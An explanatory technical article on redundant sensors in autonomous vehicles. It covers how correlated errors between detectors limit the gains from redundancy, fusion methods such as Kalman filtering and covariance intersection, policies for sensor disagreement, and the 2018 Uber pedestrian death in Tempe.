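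When only one detector raises an alarm, the chance that the object is a person is 1%, which is the base rate. One detector's alarm and the other's silence cancel out, because the two are equally reliable. This makes the choice between the rules fairly simple. Moving from a single detector to the either-sensor rule finds 4.75 more people and adds about 470 false alarms, or 99 false alarms per extra person. Moving from a single detector to the both-sensor rule trades people for false alarms at the same rate in the other direction. So if missing a person is worse than 99 false alarms, the vehicle should report on either alarm, and otherwise it should wait for both. (That leaves out how operators react to a stream of false alarms, which may make them ignore the real ones.)

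The vehicle could also miss fewer people without a second sensor by lowering the first detector's threshold, but this would cause more false alarms. The size of the increase depends on how the detector's scores are distributed. If they follow two bell curves of equal width, one for people and one for everything else, a threshold low enough to cut misses to 0.25% raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 31%. If the two sensors' errors are independent, adding the second sensor is much better, because the either-sensor rule reaches the same miss rate with a false-alarm rate just under 10%.

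The both-sensor rule works badly when one sensor is much weaker than the other. At dusk, the day camera in an earlier example found only 40 of every 100 people. If the thermal camera still finds 95, the rule would find 38, fewer than the day camera alone. Accepting a detection from either camera would find 97.

### Voting among three or more

With more detectors the team can choose how many must raise an alarm. The general name is a k-out-of-n rule: with n detectors, the vehicle reports a person when at least k of them do. If each detector raises an alarm on an object with probability q, and the detectors err independently, the chance of a report is

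P(at least k of n) = Σ C(n, j) × q^j × (1 − q)^(n − j), summed over j from k to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j detectors out of n. For people, q is the detection rate (here 95%), and for everything else it is the false-alarm rate (here 5%). The either-sensor rule is 1-out-of-2 and the both-sensor rule is 2-out-of-2.

A third detector makes a majority vote possible. Under a 2-out-of-3 rule, the chance of finding a person is 3 × 0.95² × 0.05 + 0.95³ = 99.3%. The same calculation gives a 0.7% chance of a false alarm. Both error rates fall to about a seventh of their single-detector level, which neither two-sensor rule achieves. Of the alarms raised, 58% are correct.

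Carmakers use rules of this kind. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) recommends majority voting across sensor channels because it reduces both missed objects and phantom objects that could trigger an unnecessary emergency stop. It says BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which automates driving on some roads, works on a similar principle. A main channel combines data from all the sensors and drives the car. Separate safety checks each use only one sensor channel, and the system switches to a safe fallback path if the car's state violates two or more of them.

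### When the errors coincide

Real detectors don't err independently, and a small amount of algebra shows how much this matters. Call the error rate of each detector p, and give each detector a variable that equals 1 when it errs on an object and 0 when it doesn't. The average of each variable is p and its variance is p(1 − p). The average of their product is the chance that both err, which is the joint error. The error correlation, written ρ, is the joint error minus p², divided by the variance. Rearranging gives

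joint error = p² + ρ × p(1 − p).

With ρ = 0 this is p², the independent case. With ρ = 1 it is p, and the second detector adds nothing. (If the detectors have different error rates, p² becomes the product of the two rates, and p(1 − p) becomes the product of the two standard deviations.)

If each detector misses 5% of people and their misses have a correlation of 0.3, both miss the same person with probability 0.0025 + 0.3 × 0.0475 = 0.01675. The either-sensor rule therefore reduces misses from 5% to about 1.7%, compared with 0.25% if the misses were independent. The second detector misses about a third of the people the first one missed, whereas under independence it would miss one in 20.

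False alarms can be correlated too, for instance when a deer standing head-on looks like a person in both pictures. At a correlation of 0.3, both detectors raise a false alarm on 1.7% of the 9,900 other objects, or about 166 of them, up from 25. If detections remain uncorrelated, both detectors still find 90 of the 100 people, so a confirmed alarm is right about 35% of the time. An operator who learned from a manual to expect 78% will trust these alarms far too much.

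| Error correlation | Misses when either alarm is enough | Confirmed alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 78% |
| 0.01 | 0.30% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 56% |
| 0.3 | 1.7% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 26% |
| 0.7 | 3.6% | 20% |
| 1 | 5% | 15% |

The last column assumes correlated false alarms and uncorrelated misses. Correlated misses would improve its figures slightly, because two detectors that tend to miss the same people also tend to find the same people.

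Correlated errors also shrink the second sensor's advantage over lowering a single detector's threshold. With both kinds of error correlated at 0.3, the either-sensor rule misses 1.7% of people and raises false alarms on 8% of other objects. Under the bell-curve assumption, a single detector with a lower threshold could match that miss rate with false alarms on about 12%. The second sensor is still better, but the difference may not justify its price.

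Three detectors have the same problem. Suppose the misses of each pair have a correlation of 0.3, and use a standard model in which some objects are harder than others for every detector (the beta-binomial distribution). The 2-out-of-3 rule then misses 3.4% of people, compared with 0.7% if the detectors missed independently and 5% for a single detector.

The errors of two well-designed sensors can have a correlation of 0.3 just because the sensors work in the same weather. Suppose each detector misses 1% of people in clear air and 41% in dense fog, a tenth of all encounters happen in fog, and the detectors err independently within each condition. Each detector's average miss rate is 5%, as before. The chance that both miss is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41², or 1.7%, and the correlation over all encounters is 0.3. Almost all the joint misses happen in fog, where both detectors miss 17% of people,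 compared with one in 10,000 in clear air. The 1.7% average is therefore a poor guide for an operator on any particular day.

Other shared causes of failure are in the system that processes the sensors' data. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a classification of the ways outward-looking sensors fail, points out that fusion software often assumes independent faults. The assumption is reasonable when sunlight blinds a camera but a radar keeps measuring distance. It breaks down when software freezes or delays the data before fusion, or when a sensor's recorded position or angle is wrong, because each sensor can then appear healthy on its own.

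### Why a second look with the same sensor adds little

A camera takes many pictures a second, but if one picture misses a person, the next usually does too, because the darkness, the poncho, the truck in the way or the mud on the lens is still there. If each picture had an independent 5% chance of missing a person, two in a row would both miss 0.25% of the time, and eight in a row about four times in 100 billion. With a correlation of 0.9 between two pictures, the formula gives a joint miss rate of 4.5%, against 5% for one picture.

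*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) includes this persistence in a model of how a self-driving car's errors lead to accidents. Once the car overlooks a hazard, it keeps overlooking it for a random time, until it either detects the hazard late or has an accident. For driving between intersections at 15 metres per second or more, the model uses a rate of 4,500 per hour, so the car overlooks the hazard for 0.8 seconds on average. In that time it travels at least 12 metres, and a camera taking 10 pictures a second would typically miss the hazard in about eight pictures in a row, which would practically never happen if the errors were independent.

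For the same reason, a test with a million pictures contains fewer than a million independent samples. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* makes the rough assumption that two pictures carry nearly the same information if the car has moved less than a metre between them, and that most of the correlation has gone after 10 metres. Even this may overcount the independent samples. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), which tests lidar detectors on two public driving datasets, warns that in one of them, separate scenes recorded on the same drive are not independent. That dataset may therefore contain fewer independent samples than recorded sequences.

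### Independent subsystems as a shortcut in safety testing

The multiplication rule explains why carmakers hope that redundancy will reduce the driving needed to prove a car safe. In the Mobileye paper *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) start from an estimate that human drivers cause about one fatal accident per million hours of driving. They think society will demand a thousandfold improvement from machines, to one per billion hours. Demonstrating that rate by driving would take at least a billion hours, or about 30 billion miles at 30 miles per hour, and changing even one line of the planning software would mean starting again.

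One proposal for sensing is to build three subsystems on different technologies and test each one separately. Each subsystem decides whether the current situation is dangerous, and the car follows the majority, so it misses a danger only if at least two subsystems miss it. If each subsystem misses a danger with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that both subsystems in a given pair miss it is p². There are three pairs, so the car misses a danger with probability at most 3p². The same bound holds for phantom dangers, so the chance of either kind of error is at most 6p².

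Setting 6p² equal to one in a billion gives p of about 1.3 in 100,000. Developers then have to show that each subsystem errs no more than about once in 77,000 hours, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that on the order of 100,000 hours of data would be enough, which a fleet can collect.

The paper assumes that the chance of a joint error is at most cp², where c is a constant, rather than assuming perfect independence. The bound then becomes 6cp². The argument for this condition is physical. Radar works well in bad weather but can go wrong around irrelevant metal objects, while a camera has trouble with weather but not with metal. Fog, heavy rain and snow affect both camera and lidar, but according to the paper they should cause different mistakes. The camera misses things, and the lidar reports phantom objects because its pulses reflect off particles in the air. Because the analysis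 counts misses and phantoms separately, these would not count as joint errors. The car would also drive slowly in fog, so braking for a phantom would do little harm.

A lidar may not make up for a camera's failures in fog, because fog can also shorten the lidar's range. Both sensors would then miss the same distant pedestrian.

Weast made a simpler version of the argument three years later, with a camera-only subsystem beside one that uses radar and lidar. Weast estimates that human drivers crash about twice in every 100,000 hours. If each subsystem failed that often, independently of the other, and every sensing failure caused a crash, the two would fail together four times in 10 billion hours, 50,000 times less often than a human crashes. With a correlation of 0.01 between their failures, the formula gives a 100-fold improvement.

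### Why a correlation of 0.01 is too high

The drop from 50,000 to 100 is an example of a general result in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*. When p is very small, p² is negligible and the joint error is close to ρ × p. The second subsystem then reduces the error rate by a factor of about 1/ρ, however good the subsystems are. A correlation of 0.01 therefore limits the saving in test data to a factor of about 100. The full saving requires a correlation about as small as p.

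The less often each subsystem errs, the harder it is to keep the constant c small. Dividing the joint error by p² gives c = 1 + ρ(1 − p)/p. For the example vehicle, with p at 5% and ρ at 0.3, c is 6.7, which looks like a modest departure from independence. For a subsystem that errs once in 100,000 hours, a correlation of only 0.01 makes c about 1,000. The bound on the car's error rate is then six in 10 million hours, which is 600 times the target. The argument of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues holds if c is small, but at these error rates that requires a correlation of around one in 100,000.

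*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* uses German road deaths in 2019 to estimate how redundancy changes the amount of testing needed. Directly proving that a car's perception is much safer than human drivers would take 1.5 trillion labelled pictures on the most favourable assumptions, and labelling them would cost more than €1 trillion. Two independent subsystems would reduce this to about 52 million pictures. If the subsystems' errors have a correlation of 0.01, the requirement rises to about 37 billion, including an allowance for testing each subsystem on separate data.

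A manufacturer could reply that its sensors really do have a correlation close to zero, but it would need test data to show this, and the paper calculates how much. An estimate of a correlation from N samples has a typical error of about 1/√N. If the tolerable failure rate for the whole system is T, each of two subsystems may fail at a rate of √T, and their correlation must be no larger than √T. Showing that the correlation is this small takes about 2.7/T samples at the paper's 5% significance level. Testing the whole system directly takes about 3/T samples with no failures. If T is one in a billion, either approach takes around three billion samples.

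Very low correlation means the sensors almost never fail together, so confirming this by counting joint failures requires waiting for events as rare as the accidents.

The proof covers only statistical evidence. Engineers also know from physics, without a billion hours of driving, that darkness doesn't affect radar. Such knowledge can rule out particular shared causes of failure but not ones nobody has listed, such as a common timing fault, and it is hard to see how it could support a figure like one in 100,000. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) reviewed the known methods for reducing road testing, found gaps or other serious shortcomings in every one, and concluded that none could fully replace driving on real roads. Their institute did the work with funding from a car-parts supplier that would benefit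 from less testing.

### Experiments with image classifiers

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* reports small experiments on how correlated detectors' mistakes are when people have tried to keep the detectors separate. The experiments used neural networks that sort images into categories, with one dataset of handwritten letters and another of small photographs of animals and machines. The researchers trained pairs of networks that differed in their training images, their architecture (the arrangement of their layers), their random starting values, or all three. They then compared the networks' mistakes on images that neither had trained on.

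The correlation between the two networks' errors ranged from about 0.57 to 0.74. Changing the architecture or the starting values made almost no difference. Training the two networks on separate images lowered the correlation most, from 0.71 to about 0.58 for letters and from about 0.74 to 0.66 for photographs. If the correlation is 0.58 and each network misreads about a tenth of the letters, the second network also misreads roughly six in ten of the letters that the first one misreads.

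The networks' mistakes overlapped most on images that looked easy. The researchers sorted the images into eight groups by how uncertain the networks were. The error correlation was close to 1 in the groups with the least uncertainty, and about 0.25 to 0.45 for letters in the group with the most. Agreement between two confident networks is therefore weaker evidence than it appears.

The researchers also tried to train the networks to disagree, by penalising a network for leaning towards the other network's wrong answer. A moderate penalty lowered the correlation to about 0.5 and raised the pair's accuracy by almost one percentage point, from about 93.5%. An extreme penalty brought the correlation below 0.3 but cut the networks' average accuracy from 91% to about 72%. A 3-out-of-5 vote among five networks was right on 92% of the letters, while the formula for independent voters predicts 96%.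 A single network scored 91% or 92%, so the vote added almost no accuracy.

All those networks received the same pictures. To imitate different sensors, the researchers gave each of five networks a flat view of three-dimensional handwritten digits from a different angle. The average correlation dropped to about 0.25. Adding a strong penalty lowered it to 0.15, but several networks became nearly useless. With ordinary training, each network was right on only 70% to 82% of the digits, but at least one of the five was right on 97%. A 3-out-of-5 vote scored 82%, compared with a prediction of 90% for independent errors. Different views helped more than different networks. Even the lowest of these correlations would reduce the test data needed by at most a factor of 10, according to the paper.

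These are toy problems, and the paper states that its findings do not directly apply to sensors as physically different as camera, lidar and radar. Correlations between such sensors could be lower, because two views of a digit are the same kind of image. They could also be higher, because the digit images don't include fog, darkness or distance.

### Measured correlations between camera and lidar

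*Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) compares a camera-only detector with a lidar-only detector on the same recorded drives from nuScenes, a public dataset. Of 187,544 labelled objects, both detectors found 37.8%, only the camera detector found 8.6%, only the lidar detector found 22.4%, and neither found 31.2%.

The paper doesn't give error correlations, but the formula above yields them from its published shares.

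| Objects | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both would miss if independent | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 54% | 40% | 31% | 21% | 0.40 |
| Pedestrians | 58% | 51% | 37% | 29% | 0.31 |
| Cars | 43% | 28% | 23% | 12% | 0.49 |
| Within 10 m | 19% | 16% | 5% | 3% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 43% | 31% | 20% | 13% | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62% | 43% | 35% | 27% | 0.36 |
| Beyond 50 m | 77% | 62% | 58% | 48% | 0.51 |

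So the 0.3 in the worked example is realistic for pedestrians, at least for this pair. Adding the camera to the lidar cut the share of pedestrians missed from 51% to 37%. If the two sensors' errors had been independent, it would have fallen to 29%.

Distance has much the same effect as fog did in the earlier calculation. A distant object returns few laser pulses and covers few pixels, so both sensors struggle to detect it, and the correlation between their errors rises steadily with range. Within 10 metres, where a collision is most urgent, their errors are much closer to independent. Size also matters. The camera found and the lidar missed 16.8% of traffic cones but only 2.9% of trucks, because trucks are large enough for the lidar to pick up.

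The miss rates count every labelled object, including distant and mostly hidden ones, so they are less alarming for a car than they look. The correlation between failures that would cause a crash could be quite different. The figures also depend on the detectors. The share of pedestrians that only the camera found was 6.4% with the weakest of three camera detectors and 13.7% with the strongest. Cao and colleagues did not include weather or lighting among the object attributes they analysed, and they tested neither radar nor thermal cameras.

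They counted only misses, so the numbers don't measure false alarms. *VaLID* (2024), which presents a method for checking lidar detections against camera detections, reports that on another public dataset its lidar detectors produced many false alarms, even at high confidence, and that the camera detectors' false alarms had a different and sometimes complementary pattern. That is encouraging for a rule that requires both detectors to agree, but the paper compares how the confidence scores are distributed, which doesn't show whether the two kinds of detector err on the same objects.

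### Measuring the pair on the example vehicle

The team with the small ground vehicle is in a much easier position than a carmaker. It wants to know whether the two cameras together miss about one person in 400 or one in 60, and it can find out by counting, without assuming that the cameras' errors are independent. Suppose its staged runs with both cameras include 1,000 encounters with volunteers. The team should expect two or three joint misses if the errors are independent and about 17 if their correlation is 0.3. A count of 17 would put the true joint miss rate between roughly 1% and 2.7%.

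The encounters have to be independent, however. Ten nights of 100 passes each, with the same three volunteers in the same coats, would give far less information than 1,000 passes spread over different seasons, clothing and weather. The encounters should also match the mix of conditions in which the vehicle will work, or the team should report results for each condition separately. A test with no fog would miss the part of the correlation that comes from fog.

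False alarms are easier to count. The team can drive the vehicle along a track with no people on it, where every alarm is false, and record how often both detectors raise an alarm on the same object. If this happens on 0.25% of objects, the errors look independent and an operator can rely heavily on a confirmed alarm. If it happens on 1.7%, nearly two in three confirmed alarms will be wrong.

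## Combining the readings and settling disagreements

The team needs software that matches detections in the two cameras' pictures so that it can count how often both cameras raise an alarm on the same object. The software must also merge the two measurements, follow the object as it moves, and choose an action when only one camera has detected anything.

### From separate readings to one object

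Engineers first calibrate the sensors by measuring each one's internal properties, such as a camera's focal length and lens distortion, and its position and angle on the vehicle. The software uses these measurements to convert a pixel into a direction. If something knocks the thermal camera one degree sideways, a person 40 metres away appears 70 centimetres from where the day camera shows them.

Distance estimates can be even more sensitive to misalignment. A single camera can estimate a person's distance from where their feet meet the ground in the image. If the lens is 1 metre above flat ground, a tilt of a thousandth of a radian (about 0.06 degrees) changes the estimate at 40 metres by more than 1.5 metres. Mounts also shift in use. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* suggests either adding the uncertainty of the mounting to each sensor's stated error or having the software estimate the misalignment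 continuously as the vehicle drives.

Next, the software aligns the readings in time. Each reading needs a timestamp for the moment the sensor took it, because processing and cables add delays. If a radar reading arrives 30 milliseconds late and the software treats it as current, a car approaching at 20 metres per second appears 60 centimetres farther away than it is. To handle readings that arrive very late, the software can store about a second of past estimates, insert the late reading at its proper time, and recalculate the estimates that follow.

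The vehicle also moves between readings. If it turns at 45 degrees per second, it rotates 2.25 degrees in 50 milliseconds, so a person 30 metres away appears to shift by about 1.2 metres, and the software can mistake one person for two. To prevent this, the software uses motion measurements from wheel counters and gyroscopes to convert older readings to the vehicle's current position.

The software can match readings to objects only after that. It predicts where each known object should appear and considers only detections close to that prediction, allowing a wider margin when either is uncertain. The simplest method picks the set of pairs with the smallest total mismatch, but it can swap the identities of two people whose paths cross. Some systems avoid committing early by updating each person's position with a weighted mix of the possible detections, or by keeping several pairings until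 later readings rule some out.

If the software fails to match two detections of one person, the operator gets two single-sensor alarms, each with a 1% chance of being right under the earlier figures, instead of one confirmed alarm with a 78% chance. If it wrongly matches a fence post in the day picture to a sheep behind it in the thermal picture, two false alarms become one confirmed false alarm. A pair of cameras is prone to this error because cameras measure direction much better than distance.

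### Weighting the readings and testing whether they agree

Suppose the vehicle carries a radar as well, which measures a person's distance as 50 metres while a camera measures it as 54. The radar's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, meaning that about two-thirds of its readings fall within 0.5 metres of the truth. The camera's standard deviation is 2 metres. A plain average, 52 metres, would give the poor reading as much influence as the good one. The usual method, inverse-variance weighting, weights each reading by one divided by its variance, which is the standard deviation squared:

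combined distance = (z₁/σ₁² + z₂/σ₂²) ÷ (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

combined standard deviation = 1 ÷ √(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Here z₁ and z₂ are the readings, and σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations. The radar's weight is 1/0.25 = 4 and the camera's is 1/4 = 0.25. The combined distance is (4 × 50 + 0.25 × 54) / 4.25 = 50.2 metres, with a standard deviation of 1/√4.25 = 0.49 metres.

The camera improves the precision of the distance estimate by less than 2 centimetres, but it helps far more with sideways position. At 50 metres, a radar with an angular error of 2 degrees misplaces a person by about 1.7 metres, while a camera with an error of 0.1 degrees misplaces them by 9 centimetres.

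The camera also provides a check on the radar. If both sensors are working properly and their errors are independent, the gap between their readings has a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 2²) = 2.06 metres. The 4-metre gap is 1.9 standard deviations, which working sensors would produce about one time in 20, so the pair narrowly passes the consistency test. If the camera had measured 60 metres, the gap would be 4.9 standard deviations. That should happen less than once in 500,000 comparisons if the errors follow a bell curve, so the software should flag the disagreement.

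The weighting formula does not show when readings disagree. For readings of 50 and 60 metres it gives 50.6 metres with the same standard deviation of 0.49, because the formula for the standard deviation does not include the readings. Software that reports only the merged result would therefore give a precise-looking number even when the readings seriously conflict.

An imprecise sensor is a weak check on a precise one. The radar could be wrong by 4 metres, eight times its standard deviation, and still pass the test if the camera were exactly right. With a cut-off of three standard deviations, a healthy pair fails about once in 370 comparisons, or every 37 seconds at ten comparisons a second, so the software should usually wait for repeated failures before acting. A single failure doesn't identify the faulty sensor. The pair will also pass if both sensors have measured the distance to a wall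 behind the person.

### Repeating the calculation over time

The Kalman filter, a standard tracking method, applies the same weighting method to each new reading. It predicts where the object should be now and increases the prediction's standard deviation to allow for unknown movement. It then merges the prediction with the new reading, as if the prediction came from another sensor.

Suppose the vehicle drives towards the person at 3 metres per second and the next radar reading arrives after 0.1 seconds. The filter predicts a distance of 49.9 metres. If it allows 15 centimetres for the person's own movement, the standard deviation grows from 0.49 to 0.51 metres. The new reading is 49.5 metres. After this second round, the merged estimate is 49.7 metres with a standard deviation of 0.36 metres, which is more precise than the radar alone.

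The filter can also apply the consistency test to each sensor separately, by comparing its new reading with the prediction. This helps identify the faulty sensor when two disagree, because a sudden jump usually shows up in only one of them. A slow drift is harder to find, since the prediction may drift with it.

Tracking also lets the software use evidence from several pictures. It might report a new object only after detecting it in three of the last five pictures, and keep following a person for a second or two after they step behind a tree. Requiring three detections filters out flickering false alarms but not a fence post that looks like a person in every picture. Many thermal cameras take nine pictures a second, so three detections take at least 0.2 seconds and five pictures take nearly half a second, during which the vehicle travels more than a metre.

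### Correlated errors and false precision

The formulas above assume that the sensors' errors are independent. *State Estimation* (2026) gives an extreme case in which software merges an estimate with a copy of itself. The formula halves the variance even though the copy adds no information. If the software starts with a standard deviation of 2 metres and merges the result with itself ten times, the calculated standard deviation falls to 6 centimetres while the true error stays the same.

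Something similar can happen on a real vehicle if the day and thermal cameras both estimate distance by assuming flat ground. On a slope, both would be wrong in the same direction. If each has a standard deviation of 2 metres, the formula gives 1.4 metres for the pair, but if the correlation between their errors is 0.8, the true figure is 1.9 metres. An overconfident estimate also makes the consistency test unreliable. A filter whose estimated error is 6 centimetres when the real error is 2 metres will reject a correct radar reading.

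It is easy to treat related readings as independent by accident. Corradini, Grigioni and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Accuracy and Interpretability in Multi-Sensor Fusion through Dynamic Bayesian Networks*, used two cameras and a range sensor to estimate a small robot's distance. They ran two detection programs on each camera's pictures and counted each program's output as a separate sensor, so three devices supplied five inputs. Their method can represent sensor faults and shared influences such as weather, and can calculate which sensor is probably faulty, but their experiment left out the weather and treated the five inputs' errors as independent. Two programs that process the same picture probably share some errors, so the stated uncertainty may be too small.

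If engineers know the correlation, they can include it in the calculation. If they don't, they can use covariance intersection, which replaces the two full weights with shares that add up to one:

1/σ² = ω/σ₁² + (1 − ω)/σ₂²

The software chooses ω, a number between 0 and 1, to make the result as precise as possible. *Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023) states that the result is guaranteed not to be overconfident if neither input is, however the inputs are correlated. This guarantee does not hold if a sensor's reported error is smaller than its actual error.

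For a single distance, covariance intersection works best when the better sensor gets all the weight. The radar and camera together then give 50 metres with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the camera contributes nothing. The method is more useful for a position with two directions. Suppose the radar has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres in distance and 2 metres sideways, and the camera the reverse. Treating them as independent gives a standard deviation of 0.49 metres in both directions. Covariance intersection with equal weights gives 0.69 metres in both, which is much better than the 2 metres in each sensor's weak direction but worse than the 0.5 metres in its strong one.

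*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Robust Fusion and Kalman Filtering Under Unknown Correlations* (2016) shows with a numerical example that the stated error can be far larger than the true one. Overstating the error is also a problem, because a vehicle that is unsure where a person is must leave more room or drive more slowly.

### Combining raw data, features or finished detections

So far each sensor has supplied a finished measurement. Software can also combine the sensors' data earlier, before checking whether a person is there, and this can find people whom both detectors would miss on their own.

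Suppose a detector reports a person only when a picture raises at least tenfold the odds that one is present. A half-hidden person raises the odds fivefold in the day picture and fivefold in the thermal picture, so a detector working on either picture alone reports nothing. If the two pictures provide independent evidence, together they raise the odds 25-fold, and a detector that used both would report the person.

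**Raw data.** Engineers can lay the thermal picture over the day picture and train one detector on the result. This keeps all the detail but needs almost perfect alignment. If a thermal camera has 640 pixels across a 50-degree view, a person half a metre wide and 40 metres away covers about nine pixels, and a one-degree alignment error shifts that person by about 13 pixels. With only one detector, the system also can't compare separate detections from the thermal and day cameras.

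*Real-World Deployment of Cloud-based Autonomous Mobility Systems for Outdoor and Indoor Environments* (2025) compared merging raw data with merging finished detections. For pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, merging raw data scored 0.65 out of a perfect 1 in sunshine and 0.59 in heavy snow, while merging detections scored 0.42 and 0.33. The difference was much smaller for vehicles, at about 1.0 for raw data and 0.9 for detections. The data came from several separate sensing units, which add viewpoints, so the gain from adding a second type of sensor to one vehicle could be different.

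**Features.** A neural network can first convert each sensor's data into features, which are numbers that describe patterns such as edges, shapes and movement. A second network then combines the features. This is difficult because a camera records a scene in perspective while a lidar records points in space. *BEVFusion* (2022) puts both sets of features on one bird's-eye-view map, a grid that shows the ground from above. To place the camera's features on the grid, the software first has to estimate how far away each part of the picture is.

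Earlier methods often attached camera data to individual lidar points, which are sparse, so much of the image went unused. BEVFusion, which merges camera and lidar features in a shared map, led the nuScenes benchmark when it came out, with 1.9 times less computation. Its scores are no longer current, but the shared map has become a common design. Most recent systems that combine cameras with radar also merge features, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026).

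The shared map makes it hard to check one sensor against the other, because the software has already combined their data by the time it marks a person on the map. Developers can add a separate detector for each sensor before the data is combined, but that requires more computing and training, and they have to confirm that the detectors work well enough to be a useful check.

The third option gives each sensor its own detector and merges only the **finished detections**. The team can test each detector separately, calculate the correlation between their errors, and replace one sensor without retraining the other's detector. *DecoratingFusion* (2025) points out that the system also keeps working with one sensor, but that this kind of fusion often performs worse. *All You Need for Object Detection* notes that engineers often use this method in safety-critical functions such as collision avoidance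 because it tolerates faults.

The main loss is that merging cannot recover an object that every detector missed, a limitation that *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) describes for vehicles that share their detections. In the example above, the half-hidden person never reaches the merging step. Having each detector pass on its weak candidates with their scores would recover some of these people and keep the two channels separate, but it would also let through many more posts and bushes.

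Earlier fusion can lose its advantage when it takes too long to compute. In tests with connected vehicles, *Scalable Edge-assisted Fusion and Path Prediction for Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) found that merging detections was fast but missed hidden hazards. Merging features could find those hazards, but under a heavy computing load the results were out of date by the time the vehicle used them.

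For the example vehicle, merging detections with their scores is the better starting point because its operator needs to know which camera detected what. Merging features makes more sense for a fast-moving car that must detect a half-hidden child. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* recommends merging features within a vehicle and keeping a separate path for raw data only where the safety argument requires one, such as for emergency braking that uses radar data directly.

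### What to do when only one sensor raises an alarm

Disagreements are common even with good sensors. In the earlier example of 10,000 objects, the two detectors disagreed on 950, of which about 10 were people. Suppose the vehicle travels at 3 metres per second and passes one object every 10 metres, so the 10,000 objects take about nine hours. Each needless stop takes 10 seconds, and each question to the operator stops the vehicle for 15 seconds. If errors are independent, four policies compare as follows.

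| Policy | People missed out of 100 | Needless stops | Time lost in nine hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow one chosen sensor | 5 | 495 | 1.4 hours |
| Add a third sensor and follow the majority | 0.7 | 72 | 12 minutes |
| Take the cautious action and stop for either alarm | 0.25 | 965 | 2.7 hours |
| Stop if both agree, otherwise ask the operator | 0.25, if the operator makes no mistakes | 25 | 4 hours |

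Following one sensor looks poor here because the two are equally good. It works much better when conditions favour one of them, as dusk favours the thermal camera. The software can shift between sensors gradually by increasing a sensor's stated error when its readings keep failing the consistency test, so that its weight falls in rain and recovers afterwards. A fixed rule is riskier, because a vehicle that always ignores the day camera at night will miss a person whose reflective vest shines in the headlights while the warm ground hides them from the thermal camera.

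A majority vote has the best figures in the table, but it needs a third sensor, with all the drawbacks that brings. It also fails when the same cause affects two of the three sensors. In thick fog, the camera and the lidar could outvote a radar that had correctly detected a car. At the correlation of 0.3 used earlier, the majority rule misses twice as many people as the cautious rule.

Without help from the operator, the cautious rule misses the fewest people, but it causes hundreds of stops. Slowing down causes less delay than stopping and often gives enough protection. Caution is harder to define on a motorway, where a needless stop is itself dangerous.

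Asking an operator takes the most time in this example, and only one question in 100 concerns a real person. An operator who answers 99 questions about posts and sheep may well miss the one about a person. The vehicle also has to slow down or stop while it waits, because at 3 metres per second it would travel 45 metres before the operator answered.

The software can combine these policies by choosing among them based on distance. The example vehicle needs a little over 5 metres to stop from 3 metres per second, so a disputed object 60 metres away does not require an immediate braking decision. The software can keep tracking the object, slow the vehicle as it approaches, stop if the dispute remains at 10 metres, and only then ask the operator. Many disputes should end before that, because both cameras get a clearer picture at shorter range. But waiting also delays the report to an operator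 who wants to know about a person 60 metres away. The team could have the software report such cases immediately as unconfirmed, without requiring an answer.

*Sensor Fusion* (2026), a reference page on driving technology, recommends that software be able to output "unknown" instead of forcing a choice. The vehicle can then keep more distance, slow down, ask the driver to take over, or stop. This only helps if the rest of the system treats an unknown object as a possible hazard.

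### The 2018 death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, had one lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and its automated system reported no sensor failure. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs how the software classified her.

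| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
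| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the classification changed, the software treated her as a new object and stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane would travel along it. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

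The radar estimated the pedestrian's speed 5.6 seconds before impact. When the lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, the software registered a new object with no history or known speed, so it did not combine the two sensors' readings into one track. At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, a person moves 3.6 metres between 5.2 and 2.6 seconds before impact, about the width of a lane. A lidar typically measures position to within centimetres. A filter that kept her positions would have shown that she was crossing, even if the software never identified what she was.

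The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to hold back braking for one second in emergencies, because false alarms might cause violent manoeuvres. During that second the system was supposed to verify the hazard, or the human operator in the driver's seat was supposed to take over, but the system did not alert her that the delay had begun. The software was also programmed not to brake hard after the delay if hard braking could no longer prevent the collision. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact and began to slow the car gradually. The car hit the woman at 39 mph. Braking at the system's limit of 7 metres per second squared from the start of the emergency would have cut the impact speed to under 20 mph, if the brakes had reached that limit at once.

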